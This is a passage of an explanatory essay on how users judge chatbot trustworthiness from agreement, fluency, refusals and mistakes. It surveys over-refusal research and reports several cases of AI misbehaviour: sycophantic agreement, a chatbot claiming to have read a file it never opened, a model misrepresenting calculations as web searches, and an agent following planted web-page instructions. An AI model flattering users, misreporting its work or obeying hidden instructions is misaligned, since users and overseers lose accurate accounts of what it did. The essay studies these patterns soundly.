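Suppose, for illustration, that the chatbot sides with 90% of people who are in the right and 51% of people who are in the wrong, the figure from the Reddit posts. If Marta starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that she is right about the deposit, the chatbot's agreement should raise her confidence to 64%. Agreement from a blunt friend who sides with 90% of people who are right but only 20% of those who are wrong should raise it to 82%. If the chatbot disagrees with her, her confidence should fall from 50% to 17%. She should therefore give its criticism much more weight than its support, but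 people who prefer an agreeable chatbot may give its support more weight.

### The halo effect

When people like one quality in someone, they often judge that person's other qualities more favourably too. Psychologists call this the halo effect. In a 1977 experiment, Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a lecturer who behaved either warmly or coldly. Students who saw the warm version also liked his looks and accent more, though it was the same man. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) argues that the effect extends to chatbots, with users assuming that a fluent or polite system is also competent and accurate. Some users may also assume that it is safe.

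The results on agreement look like a halo effect. The chatbot that took the user's side in a quarrel scored higher on a measure that included being meticulous, though taking someone's side is no sign of that. A more charitable explanation is that a user who is fairly sure she is in the right has some reason to think better of an adviser who reaches the same conclusion. But this holds only if the adviser would have disagreed had she been wrong. The chatbot in the experiments would not have, because the researchers had fixed its verdict in advance.

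Many of these habits make sense with human writers. If a solicitor sends Marta two clear pages about deposits with references to the right clauses, the quality of the writing helps her tell good advice from bad. Someone who didn't know the law would struggle to write that letter, and someone careless wouldn't spend an hour on it.

A language model can write those two pages in seconds, and just as smoothly when it is wrong. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, a short instruction was enough to cut a typical explanation from 115 words to 34, or to change "I am not sure" to "I am sure". In Liao and Sundar's framework, good prose used to be a cue that took a lot of effort to produce, and it now takes very little. Seymour and colleagues make the same point about links, noting that a model that can make a mistake in its answer can make the same kind of mistake in the source it cites.

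Training can make this problem worse because developers train models partly on people's ratings. If raters like sympathy, confidence and agreement, the model will learn to supply more of them whether or not the answer is right. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably already happened with agreement, and that companies have little commercial reason to reverse it. But in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too sycophantic.

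### Does polish mislead?

Gulati and Oliver go further and argue that design features produce much of the trust in chatbots, that reliability often has little to do with it, and that people should think of a chatbot as a skilled salesperson working for the company. Their position paper reports no experiment, and the studies above support its argument better for some cues than for others.

A cue can be useless without being misleading. If long explanations are equally common among right and wrong answers, length doesn't help Marta tell them apart. A cue is misleading if it is more common among wrong answers, because she would then do worse by following it than by ignoring it.

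Length is a mostly useless sign of whether an answer is correct. Longer answers may be slightly more accurate, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that errors fell by about 0.3 percentage points for every 100 extra characters. By that measure, an extra 500 characters would justify raising a user's confidence by less than two points. Confident wording is also nearly useless unless the developer has trained the model to match its wording to its real confidence, and so are links unless the user opens them.

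Even a useless cue can do harm, because it raises trust in wrong answers along with right ones. This makes things worse for people who already trust a chatbot too much, though a little unearned confidence would happen to give a more accurate view to someone who trusts it too little, like Marta's colleague who won't let it check her spelling.

Warmth and agreement can be misleading in the stricter sense. When Ibrahim and colleagues made a model warmer, it was wrong more often, especially with users who were sad or mistaken. A chatbot's agreement is still weak evidence that Marta is right about the deposit. But readiness to agree is a bad sign in an adviser, because it means siding with people who are wrong. Participants in the experiments nevertheless trusted the chatbot more for it.

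Fluency is a reasonable guide when people compare different systems. Chatbots that write clearly and stay on the subject have usually also been better at answering questions, because developers improved both abilities together. If a clumsy chatbot is right 60% of the time and a fluent one 95% of the time, someone who knows nothing else about them does well to pick the fluent one. This rule of thumb would have served most people well for years, though there are exceptions such as ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that people credited with understanding because it could keep up a conversation.

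The rule stops working once she has made her choice. The chatbot she chose writes all its answers fluently, including the 5% that are wrong, so fluency can't help her find the wrong ones. Comparing systems by fluency is also less useful than it was, because all the leading chatbots now write well.

Fluency is even less useful for judging safety than for judging accuracy. A more capable chatbot should make fewer mistakes about deposits, but if its safeguards failed, it would also give better help to someone planning a poisoning.

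## What do users conclude when a chatbot refuses?

Users can see a safeguard at work when a chatbot refuses a request, but not when it gives a fluent, friendly answer. What they conclude depends partly on why it refused. If Marta asks for next month's inflation figure to set a rent increase, the chatbot may decline because it doesn't have the information, whereas it declined her question about a nerve agent because of a policy. The wording doesn't always distinguish the two reasons, since "I can't help with that" can mean either that the system is unable to help or that its developer doesn't allow it.

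### Careful, incapable or self-protective

A user could take a refusal as a sign that the system is careful, that it is incapable, or that the company is protecting itself from lawsuits and bad publicity. In Lee and See's terms, the belief that the system is incapable is about its performance, while the other two are about its purpose.

Any of these conclusions can be right. In July 2026, ChatGPT was declining to imitate famous authors, according to Slashdot's *ChatGPT Starts Blocking Direct Requests To Copy an Author's Style*. When a journalist asked for a story opening in the style of Stephen King, it offered one with small-town dread but without King's distinctive voice. Imitating an author's style doesn't endanger anyone, so the most likely explanation is that OpenAI wants to avoid copyright trouble.

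Chatbots usually present a refusal as a matter of principle and seldom cite the system's rules or an inability to help. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. About 70% appealed to ethics, harm or the law, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the system's own rules and 1% cited inability. Refusals have also become less apologetic. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models apologised in more than 90% of their refusals in early 2024, but in 4% or less by early 2026. The study didn't ask users whether they believed the reasons given.

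### When the chatbot doesn't know

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested refusals due to lack of knowledge on 599 people in the United States. They assigned people to five groups and showed each person 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The researchers had prepared the replies in advance, including the hallucinations, but displayed them as if a chatbot were typing them.

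| Group | People | Correct answers | Hallucinations | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 121 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Few refusals, no reason given | 120 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Few refusals, with a reason | 120 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Many refusals, no reason given | 120 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Many refusals, with a reason | 118 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

The reason for a refusal was either that the chatbot hadn't found enough information or that the information conflicted. People rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5, and rated the accuracy of every reply except the refusals.

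Users were most satisfied with correct answers, less with hallucinations and least with refusals. Hallucinations scored about 1.5 points higher than refusals on satisfaction, even though users rated them 0.8 points less accurate than correct answers. Satisfaction with refusals that gave no reason averaged only 1.2. Giving a reason raised the average to 1.9 when refusals were few, but only to 1.4 when they were many, and that smaller rise could be due to chance.

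Nobody told participants which answers were false, and they rated the hallucinations at about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, close to the middle of the scale. So the ratings don't show that people like being misled, only that they were more satisfied with an answer that might be true than with no answer. That preference is reasonable for trivia but dangerous for questions about drug doses. Nahar and colleagues point out that it could also affect training, because a model that learns from such ratings would learn to guess.

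People in all five groups gave the chatbot's answers about the same accuracy ratings, and their estimates of how confident it was were also similar. This is the best evidence against the idea that users read refusals as a sign of care, because that reading should have given them more faith in the answers the chatbot did give. However, the evidence covers only refusals from lack of knowledge.

The experiment shows that people don't assume a refusing chatbot is more accurate, but it can't show whether they would learn to value refusals from a chatbot that refused the questions it would otherwise get wrong. The refusing chatbots in the experiment were right exactly half the time when they answered, just like the one that never refused, so participants were correct not to treat refusals as a sign of accuracy. By contrast, if the chatbot in the first group had refused four of the nine questions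 it got wrong, 9 of its remaining 14 answers would have been right, or 64% instead of 50%.

Refusals didn't make the chatbot look incapable either. At the end, people rated it on 13 items covering warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and willingness to use it again, and the five groups gave similar scores, even though people disliked the individual refusals. People with a strong need for definite answers, however, rated the chatbot that never refused 0.4 points higher than the ones that did. They were also worse at telling hallucinations from correct answers, so they may need refusals more than other users do.

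The highest refusal rate in the experiment was 22%, and people might be less forgiving of a chatbot that refused more. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one version of Llama 3.1 hallucinated least when it answered, but refused 57% of the questions it could have answered. Refusing harmless or answerable requests is called over-refusal.

### When a policy forbids the answer

People react worse to refusals on ethical grounds than to technical refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, read replies from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons. Technical refusals, such as a reply that the model has no live data on the price of gold, won 16%. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8%, and 4% when the other model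 gave an ordinary reply.

Much of this penalty may be a reaction to over-refusal. Pasch ran the requests that models had refused on ethical grounds through an automated moderation tool, and it flagged only 30% of them as unsafe. The others included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Unflagged requests weren't necessarily harmless, but people did judge refusals of flagged requests a little less harshly. Refusals of flagged requests won 11% of the time, compared with 7% for the rest, and refusals of requests about illegal activity won 15%.

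Chatbot Arena votes record which reply a person preferred, which may not come from the model they consider safer. Someone who asks two models how to pick a lock may well vote for the one that explains it and also conclude that it would help a burglar. The voter is also the person who wanted the answer, so the vote doesn't reflect the views of people a burglar might harm.

The wording of a refusal also affects how people judge it. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) compared four styles of denial in two studies, one on technical limits and one on policy restrictions. People found brief denials without a reason the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked denials that redirected them to something else. Similarly, longer ethical refusals won more often in Pasch's data.

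Zheng, Hu and colleagues tested policy refusals in the most detail in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025). Their 480 participants judged eight exchanges each, 3,840 in all. For each exchange, participants imagined a given motive behind the user's question. A question about experiments with household chemicals, for example, came either from a science teacher planning a lesson or from someone who wanted to cause dangerous reactions. Participants then read one of five kinds of reply and rated it on several 7-point scales. The table shows how far each kind of refusal scored above or below a full answer.

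| Reply | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −2.36 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −1.45 | +2.31 |
| Refusal with an offer of related information | −2.74 | −1.71 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −0.62 | +1.11 |

Partial compliance meant a reply that sounded cooperative and gave general information, but left out practical details and never mentioned refusing. It caused less than half as much extra frustration as a flat refusal.

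Participants rated ethical appropriateness, or how well the reply balanced being helpful with avoiding potential harm. This rating is the closest these studies come to measuring a belief about safety, although it concerns a single reply and not the system. Participants rated every kind of refusal below a full answer, so they didn't generally see refusing as more responsible.

People judged a flat refusal much less harshly when they knew the user had a harmful motive. Estimates from Zheng and colleagues imply that a flat refusal scored about 3.1 points below a full answer in ethical appropriateness when the motive was innocent, but only about 1.7 points below when it was harmful. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the motive made almost no difference, which is true on average across all the replies.

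They may still have preferred full answers because the questions were mild. One was "How do vaccines work?", and the researchers had checked that even the full answers contained nothing harmful. Refusing to explain vaccines does little to stop a person who plans to lie about them. The results are good evidence of how people react to over-refusal, but weak evidence of how they would judge the refusal Marta received.

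### Refusals in conversations about mental health

A refusal can feel more personal to someone who has been confiding in a chatbot. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 people in the US who either used chatbots for mental-health support or worked in mental health, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. The interviews contain the clearest examples of people who believed a company was protecting itself.

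One user described flat refusals as "corporate" and said they clearly came from something other than the main system. That may have been a good guess, since a separate filter can produce a refusal. Another user mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. This reply made him feel that the chatbot was no longer on his side, and he became more worried about his privacy, wondering what "they" would do with what he had told it.

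Opinions of a refusal could also change over time. One man was angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject with him, and felt he was losing a friend, but he later decided it had been right to tell him to seek help. In the survey, people who rated descriptions of refusals expected better effects in the long term (4.1 on a 7-point scale) than in the short term (3.5). Marta might judge a refusal differently after a month than after a minute.

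A third user liked that Replika, a companion app, responded to forbidden subjects by saying it was still learning to talk about them. She found this kinder than a message that blamed her. But if the real reason is a policy, such a message leads people to think the system is unable to discuss a subject when its developer has chosen not to let it.

Tang and colleagues took most of the refusals in their survey from news stories and online complaints, and their interviewees were volunteers. So their study shows that people hold these beliefs, but not how many do. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that abrupt refusals can feel like rejection to people in distress and may damage their trust in AI, though a person can feel rejected by a system and still think it is safe.

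Some people respond to a refusal by switching chatbots. One interviewee moved to Gemini after ChatGPT refused to discuss her religious practices. *User preferences for large language model refusals*, an economic study, found that proprietary models refuse more than open-source ones, which helps weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. People who leave a chatbot because it refuses too much may therefore end up with a less capable one.

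### Does a refusal make a chatbot seem safer?

No published experiment appears to have measured how safe people think a chatbot is right after it refuses. The studies above measured satisfaction, frustration, perceived accuracy, preference and ethical appropriateness, any of which could change without a change in beliefs about safety.

The closest experiment is about robots. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had people read short scenes, such as one in which a supervisor tells a robot to lift a crate above its rated capacity. Depending on the version, the robot lifts the crate, refuses and expresses worry, or refuses but offers to fetch a dolly. People judged refusals that offered an alternative to be the safest and most trustworthy responses.

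In the robot study, the danger of an overloaded crate is easy to see, and the dolly offers another way to move the load. Chatbot users often see no danger in their request and get no alternative when it is refused. The robot study therefore suggests that a refusal can make a system seem safer when people recognise the hazard. Consistent with this, people reacted more mildly to refusals when the requests were flagged in Pasch's data and when the questions were ill-meant in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

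Researchers could test this directly by showing people a plainly dangerous request and randomly varying whether the chatbot refuses or answers it. They would then ask people to rate separately how safe the chatbot is when giving everyday advice, how well it resists misuse, and how safe it is when working unsupervised. A refusal gives people some reason to rate the chatbot higher on resisting misuse. If it also raised their rating for unsupervised work, such as sorting a mailbox overnight, they would be making the same mistake as Marta.

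### What one refusal can show

A refusal shows that the system declined one request, in one wording, on one occasion. It is weak evidence of safety when nearly every system would have refused too, as with Marta's blunt question about a nerve agent. In tests by Li and colleagues, the 16 models declined 95% of requests about violent crimes but only 47% of harmful requests for specialised advice.

A chatbot that often says no doesn't necessarily have strong safeguards, though Marta might think the number of refusals is more informative and conclude that it does. Four imaginary chatbots show why. All four decline the question about the nerve agent, but they differ in how many of her 300 requests they refuse and in how often they help with a dangerous request when someone disguises it.

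| | Refuses 30 of Marta's 300 requests | Refuses 1 of Marta's 300 requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Robust:** helps with 1 in 1,000 disguised dangerous requests | Recognises danger well, but also refuses whenever it is in doubt | Recognises danger well and refuses little else |
| **Fragile:** helps with 300 in 1,000 | Blocks any request with an alarming word in it | Blocks only the bluntest dangerous requests |

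Marta can easily learn how often her chatbot refuses her requests, but she can't learn whether it would refuse a disguised dangerous request, because she never sends one. If she began by thinking that it was equally likely to refuse often or rarely, and in either case equally likely to be robust against disguised requests or not, counting refusals would still leave her at even odds that it is robust.

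A chatbot that refuses often but is easy to get around would probably mislead a user most. It might refuse to tell her which rat poison is safe to use near a playground because the word "poison" triggers its filter. She would be annoyed but might also conclude that the chatbot is very strict about poisons, even though someone who meant harm could get past the filter by avoiding the word.

Within a single system, more refusals can mean more safety, because a more sensitive filter stops more dangerous requests along with more harmless ones. But a user who sees a chatbot refuse harmless requests can't tell whether its filter is unusually sensitive or just bad at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones.

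Real models can also refuse often and still be fragile. Of the 16 models that Li and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-8B complied with the fewest harmful requests, at 8%. Yet it gave at least one harmful answer to most of the requests that Angell and colleagues repeated 10,000 times.

### From flat refusals to safe completions

Developers have begun to replace flat refusals with what OpenAI calls safe completions, such as GPT-5's reply about fireworks. In training, they judge the model's answer instead of the user's request, so the model can give whatever help is safe and leave out the rest.

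OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was safer and much more helpful than the older o3 on requests that could serve either good or bad purposes, and that its answers were less harmful when it did fail. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that users will like the change. It should also reduce over-refusal, since a model no longer has to refuse a question just because it might have a bad purpose.

A user who gets a partial answer may not realize that anything is missing, whereas a flat refusal at least shows that they have reached a limit. If a user asks about strong drain cleaners and gets only general advice, the chatbot may have withheld details or lacked them, or there may be nothing more to say. The user could mistake a deliberate omission for ignorance, or an incomplete answer for a complete one. They also wouldn't know to explain why they were asking.

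One user interviewed by Tang and colleagues said that soft refusals, which steer the conversation elsewhere, might feel gentler to newcomers. But she called them "camouflage" and had come to prefer flat refusals because she knew when she was getting one. A chatbot could avoid disguising a refusal by saying plainly what it has left out. The partial replies in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues never did this, so it isn't clear how popular they would remain if they did.

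Chatbots still refuse some requests openly. In tests by Li and colleagues, 90% of refusals were explicit, and 39% also supplied some safer help. But those requests were plainly harmful, and safe completions matter most for borderline ones. Marta would probably still get a clear refusal to her question about a nerve agent. If she noticed fewer refusals on other topics after an update, she couldn't tell whether the company had weakened its safeguards, reduced unnecessary refusals or only made the same limits harder to see.

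## What do users conclude when a chatbot makes a mistake?

Two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same chatbot mistake, even though a mistake seems easier to interpret than a refusal. When Marta's chatbot gave her the wrong weekday, she laughed and kept using it. Her colleague only heard about the mistake, but won't use the chatbot even to check her spelling. Which of them is right depends on how much a failure at one task indicates about the chatbot's performance on others. Most experiments on this question measure trust in accuracy, but a few measure whether people think an AI would act immorally, which is closer to a belief about safety.

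### Failing an easy task

A person who can't add 7 and 5 probably can't do algebra. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) argues that people make the same kind of inference about AI, even though it may not hold for AI. The paper calls this human projection, and its theory has two parts.

The first part describes how people judge one another. An observer thinks each person has some level of ability, at mathematics for example, and each problem has some level of difficulty. More able people succeed more often, and everyone succeeds less often on harder problems. The theory also assumes that failing an easy problem is a stronger sign of low ability than failing a hard one.

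| | Able person | Weak person |
|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 1% | 10% |
| Fails a hard problem | 40% | 80% |

If an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that someone is able, a failure on the easy problem should lower that to 9%, but a failure on the hard one only to 33%. Solving the easy problem should raise it only to 52%, while solving the hard one should raise it to 75%.

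The second part is the projection. The observer doesn't know what an AI finds difficult, so she leans on what people find difficult:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

Here λ ranges from 0, where she judges the AI on its own terms, to 1, where she judges it as if it were a person. Judging it as a person misleads her when the tasks that are hard for the AI differ from those that are hard for people, as with a model that passes a business-school exam but miscounts the letters in "strawberry". If an AI's failures are unrelated to how hard people find a task, failing an easy task is no worse a sign than failing a hard one.

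To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test in August 2023. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people recruited online, but it missed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty. Another 911 people then predicted its performance. They overestimated it on the easiest problems, expecting it to solve around 90%, and underestimated it on the hardest, expecting around 65%.

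Participants also saw how ChatGPT had done on one problem and revised their prediction of whether it would solve a different, hard one. As the theory predicts, their confidence fell further when ChatGPT failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and rose further when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one. But difficulty mattered less for failures than for successes. The regression estimates imply a gap of only about 5 percentage points between easy and hard failures, compared with about 13 between easy and hard successes.

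ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and a current model would solve nearly all of these problems. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people reason from a chatbot's failure, which may not change as models improve, rather than about where today's chatbots fail. Dreyfuss and Raux don't call this reasoning a mistake. Someone who knows little about AI would naturally begin by assuming that problems people find hard are also hard for a chatbot.

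### All or nothing

Projection can also lead people to use an AI for everything or for nothing. Someone who sees it beat people at hard problems concludes that it is more able and expects it to beat them at easy ones too. Someone who sees it do one task badly may stop using it altogether, and then sees no further results that might change her mind.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this by asking participants to make 60 decisions. Each time, participants chose a person or an AI to solve a math problem, then learned whether the chosen solver had succeeded. Half the problems were at grade-school level and half at high-school level. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% at each level. The best policy was therefore to give the grade-school problems to people and the high-school problems to the AI. After the 60 decisions, participants made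 a final choice for ten more problems of each kind.

For 59 of the participants, the researchers called the AI Morgan, gave it a human-like logo and displayed its sample answers as if someone were typing them. For the other 58, they called it a "black box" and left out anything that suggested a person. In the Morgan group, 34% handed all the final problems to the AI, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best choice was also less common in the Morgan group, at 55% compared with 73%.

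Full adoption was only slightly worse than the best choice here. On average the AI alone would solve 13.2 of the 20 problems, compared with 14.4 for the best split and 10.1 for people alone. The groups were also small, and they came from the second of two samples. In the first, with 309 people, the black-box presentation also reduced full adoption but didn't lead more people to the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think those participants misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so they labelled the problems by school level the second time. Commercial chatbots mostly have a human-like presentation, as Morgan did. Across the two samples, there is stronger evidence that this encourages people to use an AI for everything than that a black-box presentation leads to good decisions.

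### Equally useless answers

The same researchers ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey picks the closest match to a user's question from a library of answers that people have checked, so its mistakes are sound answers to the wrong question. The researchers chose pairs of answers from real conversations. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one was a more understandable mix-up. For example, when a user wanted to know which car seat to buy, one answer explained where in the car to install the seat, and the other discussed brands of baby food.

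In the experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents read three useful answers and then two useless ones. One group saw the more reasonable of each pair of useless answers, and the other saw the less reasonable. Both groups lost confidence in the chatbot, but the less reasonable answers caused an 80% larger drop in expected accuracy and a 75% larger drop in trust. Given a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 49% of those who had seen the more reasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of the others. Over the next three weeks, only about 15 people (3.3%) in the first group and 6 (1.3%) in the second used it.

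People may lose the most trust in a chatbot over the mistakes that are least likely to mislead them. A person who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food would seem confused or inattentive. From Dewey, such an answer only means that the matching went wrong, and most of its answers were very useful. No parent would mistake advice on baby food for advice on car seats, but a parent might not notice that an answer described the right seat for a slightly older child, and that mistake could do real harm.

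### How far a mistake carries

A chatbot's mistake on one question doesn't always change how people expect it to do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected nearly 19,000 judgements from an online survey. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they left the estimate unchanged.

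The researchers trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their beliefs. It predicted a revision in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Revisions were likely when the subjects seemed related, such as chemistry and metabolism, and unlikely when they didn't, such as a sitcom and arithmetic.

Vafa and colleagues then simulated what would happen if people relied on a model wherever they expected it to be right. When mistakes mattered little, GPT-4 did best of the eight models they compared. When users needed to be 99% sure before relying on an answer, it did worst, though the scores were close together. Its successes had led people to expect it to succeed on other tasks where it then failed. Those models are now outdated, but the same thing could happen with better ones, since a user who sees fewer mistakes gets fewer warnings. *This human study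 did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a related problem, which Mancoridis and colleagues named "potemkin understanding". A model may define a metaphor correctly and then fail to recognise one, which is hard to imagine in a person.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated assistant for three jobs in random order. It was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures, and participants saw the correct answer every time. Participants whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one job began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a job, people revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required.

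Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational user would judge the assistant afresh on each task. That seems too strict, because the assistant was the same throughout, and a system that is unreliable at one task may be unreliable at another. But their results suggest that people can learn too little about a task from a mistake the assistant makes on it, while still letting that mistake affect what they expect on other tasks.

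The most direct later test of easy and hard mistakes found little difference between them. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram.

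Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids differed by only about one cent between failures on simple diagrams and failures on complex ones, which could easily be chance. But participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid clearly less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones. Failures on simple diagrams also lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more than failures on complex ones did.

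The study's design may explain why this result differs from the earlier ones. Participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty and then got a summary of the results, so they could see where the tool failed and had less need to guess at its overall ability. Bids were only 6 cents lower at a 50% error rate than at 10%, even though the average value of a 50-cent reward was 20 cents lower (25 cents instead of 45). Some of the risk came from participants' own work, since they had to write the descriptions themselves, but the small drop also looks like the slow learning that Biswas and colleagues found.

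### Aversion, appreciation and selective caution

Psychologists studied reactions to machines' mistakes long before most people had used a chatbot. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion, which Anthis and colleagues summarise as people abandoning a fairly simple algorithm after seeing even a minor mistake, and judging it more harshly than they would a human adviser. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite. They found that people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, which they called algorithm appreciation.

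Both can be true, because aversion starts when people see the algorithm make a mistake, and they may have preferred it until then. The experiments by Jones and colleagues are consistent with this. People at first deferred to the AI adviser much more than to human ones. After it made mistakes, it lost most of that advantage, but people did not avoid it.

The kind of task also matters. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises studies from 2019 in which consumers discounted an algorithm's advice on tasks that seemed subjective, even where algorithms often outperformed people. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection could help explain the conflicting findings, because it makes people too optimistic about some tasks and too pessimistic about others.

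Reactions to mistakes in everyday use are harder to measure. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, about their experience with ChatGPT. Among the 187 who used language models, 49% said hallucinations hadn't changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a significant one. Half said they checked answers selectively, 38% said they always checked and 11% said they never did. One participant explained, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but reported only 70–80% trust for anything that had to be correct.

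Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations make people more selective without destroying their general trust. The comments support this, and very few participants described using ChatGPT less. But half of the users reported losing some trust. The 49% whose trust hadn't changed may include people who had nothing to react to, since 18% said they had never encountered a hallucination and 14% weren't sure. Some participants lost trust during the survey itself, when they saw an example. One who had used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust."

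People also may not check as much as they say they do. Some of Ryser's participants said they checked everything but also relied on the chatbot's summaries without question. When Yazan and colleagues recorded people's browsing, nearly a third never opened an ordinary web page, whereas only 11% in this survey said they never checked. The two studies differ in many ways, but selective caution is probably less common in practice than in questionnaires.

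### Does one AI's misconduct count against the others?

Users can take a chatbot's false statement as a sign of incompetence or dishonesty. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), an analysis of Reddit discussions, separates systems that fail at their task from systems that users believe are deceiving them, and it lists made-up facts under deception. A user who suspects dishonesty has reason to doubt much more than one answer.

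After a chatbot makes a mistake, a user may also begin to doubt other systems. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) gave 720 people a story about a chatbot or human assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it installed ordinary software and kept working. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and assistants of its kind in general, were to act immorally. One item was about doing something illegal after an authority figure had forbidden it, which is close to the question of how a system behaves unsupervised.

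On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating for chatbot assistants in general was 2.74 after the innocent story and 3.93 after the misconduct. For human assistants it rose from 2.67 to 3.49, but the difference between the two increases wasn't statistically significant. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the researchers named the assistant Ezal and widened the groups from assistants to all AIs and all humans. An AI's misconduct still made people think worse of AIs in general, but a human's misconduct didn't make them think worse of humans.

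That comparison is a little lopsided, because everyone is human and has met thousands of other people. The misconduct was also fictional and deliberate, unlike most mistakes users see, and the ratings measured moral judgements rather than trust. But ordinary failures also seem to affect how people judge other systems. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with more than 3,000 participants, in which an AI's wrong decision about welfare payments counted against other AIs more than an official's counted against other officials. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

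Some of this distrust is sensible. Two chatbots may run on the same model, as Fable and Mythos do, and different companies use similar training methods, so a fault in one chatbot is a reason to look for it in another. Two human assistants have much less in common. But distrusting all AIs equally ignores large differences between models, such as those Angell and colleagues found when they repeated harmful requests. It also gives users no reason to choose a better chatbot.

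### When a mistake is a warning about safety

How much a mistake reveals about safety depends on its cause. Language models have miscounted the letters in words largely because they process text in chunks instead of letter by letter. That has no obvious connection with whether a chatbot would help a poisoner, so a safe system and a dangerous one are about equally likely to make the error. The error may look like human stupidity, but it is almost no evidence of whether the system is dangerous.

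Suppose Marta uploads a lease and asks whether the tenant can leave early. The chatbot replies that it has read the lease and found no early termination clause. She then notices that the upload failed, so the chatbot has reported work it didn't do. This might bother her less than a spelling error, and the answer could even be right. But if the chatbot does the same while working as an agent, it might report that it has sent a legal notice when it hasn't.

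A mistake is evidence of a serious fault if systems with the fault make it much more often than systems without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of systems that often misreport their work would make a false claim like this within eight months, compared with 5% of systems that rarely do. If Marta started out 50% confident that her system was unreliable in this way, she should now be 92% confident. If 33% of the unreliable systems and 30% of the others would get a weekday wrong in that time, the wrong weekday should raise her confidence only from 50% to 52%.

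| Mistake | Possible cause | Serious failure that could share the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Miscounts the letters in a word | Processes text in chunks | None obvious |
| Gives the wrong weekday | Unreliable at working out dates | Puts an invalid deadline in an eviction notice |
| Claims to have read a file it never opened | Reports steps it hasn't taken | Reports that a gas safety check is booked when it isn't |
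| Drops a right answer when the user objects | Sycophancy | Agrees that a user should stop taking a medicine |
| Obeys a sentence hidden in a web page | Treats what it reads as instructions | Forwards private mail to an attacker |

By this test, Marta was too relaxed about the weekday and her colleague was too strict. The mistake is a good reason to check every deadline the chatbot works out, but it doesn't show how the chatbot handles spelling or nerve agents.

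The third row has a real counterpart in "calculator hacking", in which an OpenAI model presented its sums to users as web searches. Even if the sums were correct, the model's account of what it had done was misleading, and a user who relies on an agent overnight has little other evidence of what it did.

Users rarely know why a chatbot made a mistake. The false claim about the lease might come from a general tendency to report unfinished work as done, or from a fault in how one app handles failed uploads. Marta could learn more by asking for exact quotations from other documents, including one she hasn't attached. If the chatbot invents a quotation from the missing document, the problem extends beyond the lease upload. If it points out that the document is missing, she has some evidence against a general tendency, though only for requests like these.

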